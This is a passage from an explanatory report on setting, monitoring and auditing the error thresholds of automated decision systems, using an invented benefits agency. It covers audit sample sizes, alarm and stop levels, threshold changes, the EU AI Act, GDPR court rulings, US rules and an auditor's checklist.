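| More claimants with several employers | 30% | 140 of 7,000 | 2% |

An agency that monitored only the abstention rate would investigate the third month but not the second. The third month needs attention only because 1,000 more files have arrived in the officials' queue.

SHIFT-JEV includes an extreme version of the second month, removing the right option from each question so that every possible answer was wrong. In one training run, Qwen3-0.6B with the learned score abstained on 33% of these questions, compared with 39% when the options were only reordered. Qwen3-4B abstained on 14%, compared with 9% when the options were reordered. Selective risk was 100% for both models, but neither abstention rate would have looked alarming.

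### Auditing accepted decisions

The remedy is to have people re-decide a random sample of accepted decisions without seeing the system's answer. Once the system acts alone, nothing else in the process provides this check. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that if radiologists stop reading the X-rays that software reports as normal, hospitals lose their usual checks for discrepancies. They suggest that radiologists read a random selection of these X-rays. They consider incident reports insufficient because staff file so few.

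The size of the audit depends on the rise it has to detect. If selective risk is normally *p*₀ and the agency wants to notice a rise to *p*₁, it needs about

n = [ (1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

audited decisions. The number 1.645 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.842 sets the chance of detecting the rise at 80%. For a rise from 2% to 4%:

n = [ (1.645 × 0.140 + 0.842 × 0.196) / 0.02 ]² ≈ 390

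With 390 decisions, the agency would expect about 8 errors in a normal month and 16 after the rise, and would raise the alarm at 13 or more. The formula is an approximation. The exact chance of a false alarm is 5.3%, and the exact chance of detecting the rise is 78%.

For the invented agency, 390 is about one in 20 of the month's accepted decisions. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each takes 98 hours, nearly all the time one official has for reviews. Detecting a rise to 3% would take about 1,400 decisions, so an agency that wants early warning of small changes needs much more reviewing time. Small groups again need extra sampling, since only about 39 of the 390 claims would come from people born abroad.

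### Late outcomes and repeated checks

Waiting for complaints or appeals is much slower than auditing decisions. If claimants in the invented example have three months to appeal and selective risk doubles on 1 January, the system makes about 480 extra wrong decisions before the first appeal period ends. An audit avoids most of this delay because officials can work out the right amount from the file. A lender has to wait for the outcome even in an audit, because nobody can tell from a loan application whether the borrower will repay.

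Solozobov calls this wait the "blind period" and simulated periods of 30 to 180 days on about 590,000 card transactions. A combination of indicators that needed no outcomes detected every change that altered the inputs, but none of the changes in which fraud took a new form while the inputs looked the same. Averaging the system's own risk scores does not solve the problem either, because the estimate is reliable only if the scores are still calibrated. If they are not, it tends to be too favourable when the agency most needs an accurate one.

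Drift detectors can still help audits find changes sooner. Cao notes that a monitor that checks one decision in every 100 may miss the first 99 decisions after a change. In Cao's design, a change in the inputs triggers intensive checking, but only the checked results can raise the alarm. Separate scheduled checks cover changes that don't affect the inputs. The drawback is that a harmless change in the inputs can use up the checking budget, because it may trigger checks on nearly every decision.

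Repeated checks also produce more false alarms. If each monthly audit has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. To keep that chance at 5% over the year, the agency could allow 5% / 12 = 0.4% for each audit, but it would then need about 710 decisions a month to have the same 80% chance of detecting the rise. Checking the results every day and stopping when they look bad has the same problem, which is harder to notice because the agency thinks of the daily checks as one test.

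Some methods let you check the error rate any number of times. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) computes a lower bound that, with a chosen probability, never exceeds the true error rate at any point during monitoring. The method raises an alarm when this bound exceeds the error rate before launch by more than a set tolerance. To compute the bound, it uses a few true answers to correct the bias in many answers from another model. In a test with increasingly noisy pictures, the error rate passed the limit at step 600. The method raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 using the true answers alone. A method with no true answers never raised it.

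Zhang and colleagues track the average error rate since monitoring began. This average is suited to detecting lasting deterioration, but it reacts slowly when a system has been monitored for a long time. If the invented agency's error rate were 2% for a year and then rose to 4%, the average would take another year to reach 3%. An agency should therefore test recent decisions separately.

### Alarm levels and the safe state

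The organisation needs to decide in advance how it will respond to an alarm. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting separate warning and stop levels, and suspending the system when safety is at risk. The schedule below applies this to the invented agency. Its daily and weekly checks resemble those in *State of the AI*, which describes a hospital programme that looks for technical failures every day and for drift every week.

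| Invented check | How often | Level | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing scores, unexpected version numbers | Daily | Any | Hold the affected claims |
| Abstention rate, mix of decisions, changes in the inputs | Weekly | Outside the normal range | Audit more claims of the affected kind |
| Errors in 390 audited decisions | Monthly | 13 or more | Audit another 390 at once and look for the cause |
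| Errors in 390 audited decisions | Monthly | 17 or more | Go to the safe state |

If selective risk is still 2%, the stop level causes a false alarm in about 3% of years. It would catch a rise to 4% in about 40% of months, and a rise to 6% in more than 90%. The warning level reacts to smaller changes and gives more false alarms, which is acceptable because a warning only leads to another audit.

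A stricter policy is to stop whenever the audits cannot show that the system is within its limit. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that samples recent decisions and computes an upper bound on their error rate. If the bound exceeds the limit, the controller passes cases to people and schedules either a return to an earlier model or retraining. On three simulated image streams where the correct answers arrived late, it had 0 or 1 safety violations. A system that only raised alarms had 46 to 63, and one that only abstained on uncertain cases had 14 to 27.

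This policy needs larger samples. With 8 errors in 390 decisions, the invented agency's upper bound on the error rate would be about 3.7%, above its 3% limit, although nothing had changed. It would have to combine about three months of audits to bring the bound below 3%, and older results would then dilute any recent rise in errors.

Lamaakal and colleagues also assume that handing cases over costs one fortieth as much as retraining. If the hypothetical agency stopped all automatic decisions, officials would have to decide 8,000 more claims a month, which would take 2,000 hours and require 19 more officials. Without the extra staff, officials would fall behind or approve claims in a hurry. The agency could instead stop automatic decisions only for claims with the new payslip layout, or only for denials, and decide in advance which payments can wait.

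Returning to the previous version of the model helps if an update caused the errors. If the payslips have changed, the old version will probably misread them too. Tightening the threshold is not always safe. SHIFT-JEV switched to its cautious threshold after an alarm. On exam questions with Qwen3-0.6B, this cut the share of streams over the limit from 98% to 44%. On the requests outside the listed options, the share rose from 20% to 38%, because the remaining answers were no safer than the ones the switch had removed.

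### Changing the threshold or the model

Investigators need more than the score, the threshold and the version numbers to find the cause of an alarm. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* recommends also recording the conditions under which each input was made, the final human decision and the reason for accepting or rejecting the AI's suggestion. The benefits agency would log the version of the form and the source of each document. It should also log which decisions it audited, the chance each had of being selected for audit, the audit result and any later appeal.

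A new threshold changes which people get a decision without review, so the agency should treat it as a new version of the system. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* groups a changed threshold with a retrained model or an altered input, and calls for a new assessment of the performance claim after any of these changes. The change request should state the reason, the expected number of errors of each kind, the effect on the review queue, who approved the change and how to undo it.

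Permission to change the control should depend on whether the change makes it stricter or looser. Anyone on duty should be able to stop automatic decisions at once, and the manager of the review team should be able to tighten the threshold to a value that has already passed testing. Only the person accountable for the decisions should be able to loosen it, and only after a test. Pressure to loosen it can come from the people who use the results. UK police forces, for example, complained that a stricter match threshold produced too few leads, and got it reversed.

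The invented agency's original test certified the thresholds 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 together, so the agency can tighten its threshold to 0.10 without a new test if the claims have not changed. Officials would then receive another 500 claims a month, which would add 125 hours of work. The agency cannot loosen the threshold to 0.20, because that threshold failed the test.

The control needs to be tested again whenever the supplier updates the model, anyone retrains the risk score, or a form, document type or benefit rule changes. An alarm should not automatically lead to retraining, because the new training data may contain the same fault. Before using a new version in decisions, the agency should run it alongside the old one on recent claims that its developers have not seen.

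A small test can lead a team to accept a bad update or reject a good one. Saeed and colleagues accepted an update only if it clearly improved accuracy on 80 new cases and lowered accuracy on old ones by no more than 5 percentage points. This rule correctly rejected every update that had nothing new to learn from. It also rejected an update for financial tweets in all three runs of Qwen3-4B, because 80 cases were too few to confirm gains of 2.5 to 7.5 points. Other training methods showed that the model could improve on this task.

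They then certified new thresholds for the updated models on only 160 cases per task. In the one training run they checked, 11.6% of Qwen3-0.6B's accepted answers were wrong even on its familiar tasks, exceeding the 10% limit. If the hypothetical agency's new version also has a selective risk of about 2%, the agency needs another sample of about 2,000 claims, with 1,600 accepted decisions, to certify the same 3% limit again.

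## Recording the justification and meeting the law

Two years after launch, a claimant's lawyer may ask why the threshold was 0.15 and not 0.10. The agency can answer only if it wrote down its reasons at the time. European Union law will require much of this record for high-risk systems, but the organisation responsible for each system will have to choose the numbers.

### What the EU AI Act requires

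The AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats a system as high-risk if Annex III of the Act lists its use, or if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits, so the invented claims system would be high-risk. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, then sells it or puts it into use under its own name. An organisation that uses the system is a deployer, so an agency that builds a system for its own use is both provider and deployer.

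The table summarises the main requirements, using the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Part of the Act | What it requires | What the agency needs for its threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | Remaining risks that someone has judged acceptable; tests against limits set in advance | A written error limit that predates the test |
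| Article 10, data | Relevant, sufficiently representative data; a record of assumptions and gaps | An account of missing answers, such as denials nobody appealed |
| Article 12, logging | Automatic records of events over the system's lifetime | The score, threshold and versions for each decision |
| Article 13, instructions for use | Expected accuracy, known limits and, where appropriate, results for particular groups | The conditions under which the test result applies |
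| Article 14, human oversight | People who can understand, override and stop the system | Reviewers with the time and evidence to disagree |
| Article 15, accuracy | An "appropriate level of accuracy" throughout the system's life | Checks after launch as well as before |
| Annex IV, technical documentation | The accuracy measures, with reasons for choosing them | A reason for reporting selective risk or another rate |

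The Act sets no numerical threshold, either as a maximum error rate or as a score above which a system must abstain. Article 9 requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but these are pass marks for a test, like the agency's 3% error limit. The words "prior defined" rule out choosing the limit after seeing the result.

The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, so a benefits agency has to decide whether to log the score and threshold. Providers must keep logs under their control for at least six months and technical documentation for ten years. Six months may be too short if a claimant appeals and then goes to court. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many errors human reviewers catch, so a provider could supply every oversight tool in the article and reviewers could still approve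 nearly everything.

Providers assess their own compliance, with no outside body involved, for every use on the Annex III list except biometrics. Authorities can demand the documents later, so the first outsider to read the justification for a benefits system may be a regulator investigating a complaint.

Article 4a, added by the 2026 amendments, lets deployers as well as providers use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to look for bias. They may do so only if other data would not work, and they must restrict access, record why they needed the data and delete it afterwards. An agency can therefore no longer assume that privacy law prevents it from checking error rates by ethnic group.

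### Application dates and draft standards

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amending law, postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. A system already in use by the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. If the invented agency launched its system in 2026 and didn't change its design, it could use the system for more than three years before these requirements applied.

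A change of threshold might end that grace period, since the Act does not list which design changes are significant. Once the requirements apply, a new assessment is also required after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The agency should therefore describe in its first assessment the thresholds it may later switch to. Tightening the threshold from 0.15 to 0.10, which passed the original test, would then be a planned change, while loosening it to 0.20, which failed, would probably count as a substantial modification.

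Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. This presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

The two drafts most relevant to a threshold had not reached that stage by July 2026. The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, went out for comment in May 2026. Its text, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so a provider could follow it fully and still choose a poor error limit.

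The parts of the other draft, prEN 18229, have changed. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia (2025) listed the second part as "Accuracy and robustness". By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, listed three parts, on logging, transparency and human oversight. It listed no general standard for accuracy, but it covered only the major projects, and the Commission has asked for such a standard.

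The logging part also went out for comment in May 2026, and CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives a forecast publication date of 30 May 2027. The draft would require a provider whose system could cause irreversible harm to keep logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its cause. The final text may come quickly if the draft passes the comment stage and skips the formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that in that case the comments wait for the next version. A provider that relies on the first edition may therefore be following a text with known but uncorrected faults.

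### Four choices inside "appropriate accuracy"

The law doesn't set a number, so someone has to decide what "appropriate" means. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) divides that decision into four choices, each involving a judgement about which harms matter. Its example is an app for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, that claims 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that an app that never reported it could score about as well in the general population.

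The first choice is what to measure. In the invented claims system, a selective risk of 2% gives a wrongful denial the same weight as a small overpayment. The second choice is how to balance several measures. When the agency combines its errors into an average cost of 400, a reader can't see that it treats a wrongful denial as nearly four times as bad as a wrong payment amount. The third choice is how to measure, including whose claims are in the test sample and how much uncertainty to report. The last choice is the pass mark. If the standard is human performance, the provider has to say whether it means an average official or the best one, and whether the system must match that official for every group.

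Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect standards to prescribe a procedure and leave most of these choices to providers, with enforcement authorities judging the result. The risk management draft fits that prediction. They argue convincingly that uniform limits could not work across uses as different as medical devices and policing. But without uniform limits, the provider of a benefits system sets its own and then judges whether it has met them. Documentation makes a bad choice easier to challenge, though usually after the system has begun making decisions.

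### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them with safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. The agency's accepted decisions would fall under this article, so the agency would need a law that permits them.

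Passing cases to a person does not always avoid Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate the probability that someone will repay a loan. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. Had the EU court ruled otherwise, the credit agency could have said that it made no decision, and the lender could not have explained the score.

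A "flag only" design can therefore still involve automated decisions, even though officials formally make every decision. The Court set no percentage for how often a person must depart from the score. Frequent agreement with the score proves little by itself, because most of the invented system's held proposals are right. There is better evidence that a person made the decisions if officials open the file, have authority to change the outcome and correct most of the wrong proposals.

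SCHUFA's score measured case risk and pointed towards a particular answer. A decision-risk score only determines who decides, so the ruling may apply less directly to it. But officials who see the system's proposal may draw strongly on the proposal instead of the score. Holding a case can also do serious harm if the claimant waits four months for help with rent. The Court did not consider whether such a delay counts as a decision, and an agency should not assume that it doesn't.

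A second ruling, in case C-203/22, sets out what people can learn about such decisions. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, in a form she could understand. A complex formula is not enough, but showing how different personal data would have changed the result may be enough. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much to disclose.

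A letter that says only "score above threshold" would fail that test. The agency could instead write that two payslips were missing and that the system would have decided the claim if they had been included. Someone would first have to rerun the claim to check that this is true.

### Rules in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but some laws restrict automated denials in particular fields. Arizona's House Bill 2175, which took effect on 1 July 2026, requires a health insurer's medical director to review each claim individually before the insurer denies it as not medically necessary. The director must use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since 2025, allows only licensed professionals to make such denials.

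An insurer cannot use a low error rate to justify issuing these denials without a reviewer. It can still let a system approve claims alone, so the lawful design has a threshold for approvals and sends every proposed denial to a professional. If the invented benefits agency followed the same rule, its officials would need 250 hours a month to decide the 1,000 denials that the system now issues alone.

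Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons when the law entitles the applicant to them. Failing to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason under the regulation. An American lender, like an Austrian phone company, therefore needs a record of what produced the score.

### The justification file

A justification file should start with a claim that someone could prove wrong, followed by the evidence for it. If the file contains only test reports, readers have to guess what the tests were meant to establish. The invented agency makes two claims, because a low error rate among accepted decisions doesn't show that the whole process works.

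| Part of the file | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| First claim | On claims like those tested, at most 3% of the decisions the system issues alone are wrong |
| Second claim | The whole process produces fewer wrong decisions than officials deciding every claim |
| Purpose | Decide housing-support claims with a score of 0.15 or less; pass the rest to officials; refuse none |
| Harm | A wrong amount costs 260 and a wrongful denial 1,000, including the harm to the claimant |
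| Meaning of the score | Chance that the proposed decision is wrong, calibrated on claims decided in 2025 |
| Data | 2,000 previously unused claims with known right answers |
| Cost inputs | Average error 400; review 40; officials wrong on 5% of all claims |
| Rejected threshold of 0.10 | Would hold 500 more claims a month, 12% of them wrong, too few to justify the reviews |
| Rejected threshold of 0.20 | Would accept 500 more claims a month, 17% of them wrong; failed the 3% limit |
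| Test result | 32 of 1,600 accepted decisions wrong; at most 2.7% with 95% confidence |
| Group results | Selective risk of 8% for claimants born abroad and 1.3% for everyone else |
| Review capacity | Held claims need 500 hours a month; five officials have 525 |
| Monitoring | Monthly audit of 390 accepted decisions; warning at 13 errors, stop at 17 |
| Owner | The director of claims, who alone may approve a looser threshold |

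The entries do not justify a launch when taken together, although each looks reasonable on its own. The monthly audit adds 98 hours, which brings the total to 598 and requires a sixth official. This would be easy to miss if the monitoring plan and the staffing plan were in separate documents.

The group results are a more serious problem. The first claim is true on average, but the error rate for claimants born abroad is far above 3%. The remedy suggested earlier, holding every claim with a mismatched name, might add as many as 800 reviews a month, or 200 hours of work. The agency would then need eight officials. It would also need a new test, because the certificate describes a control without this rule.

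The second assertion depends on officials' error rate on held claims, which the file does not contain. Officials deciding all 10,000 claims would get 500 wrong. The system alone gets 160 wrong, so the process is better only if officials get fewer than 340 of the 2,000 held claims wrong, an error rate below 17%. Their 5% error rate is for all claims, so the agency should measure their rate on held claims before making the assertion.

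The agency should date every entry and keep old versions, including failed tests, so that a later reader can tell whether it set the 3% limit before seeing the result. Someone who did not build the system should also write down the best objections to each claim, and the owner should answer them in the file. Before using a high-risk system, a public authority must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. The 2026 amendments let it refer to its existing data protection assessment instead of repeating that work.

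### Questions for an auditor

An auditor can check whether a document exists with a yes or no, but needs judgement to decide whether the threshold is right for the system's purpose. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a checklist for the Act's accuracy requirement, lists that decision among the points that need an assessment in context. The auditor still needs to know in advance which answers are unacceptable.

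| Question | Answer that should count as a failure |
|---|---|
| What does a score of 0.14 mean? | "Low risk", or a percentage that nobody has compared with actual errors |
| Who chose the error limit, and when? | "The law sets it", or a date after the test |
| Which thresholds did you reject? | None, or no record of the reasons |
| How many systems, thresholds and samples did you test? | Only the successful test is on file |
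| What did you do with cases that had no known answer? | Counted them as correct, or left them out without saying so |
| Which group has the highest selective risk? | "We don't use personal characteristics", with no test by group |
| How often do reviewers correct a wrong proposal? | An override rate, or "a person checks every case" |
| How many accepted decisions were wrong last month? | The number of complaints or appeals |
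| What would you tell a person whose case was held? | "The score was above the threshold" |
| Who can loosen the threshold? | Anyone who can edit the settings, or a manager who needs no new test |
| What result would make you stop the system? | "We would decide at the time" |

"We don't know yet" is an acceptable answer to some of these questions before launch, if the file records who will find out and by when. Once the system is deciding cases alone, that answer should count as a failure, because people are already bearing a risk that nobody has measured.

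The auditor should also test the answers against the records, using claims she selects herself. In the benefits agency, she could draw 20 accepted and 20 held claims at random from the log and ask staff to reconstruct each one, from the claimant's documents to any payment. If staff cannot find the threshold that applied on the day, or if a payment went out after an official had rejected it, the written justification does not describe the control the agency is using.
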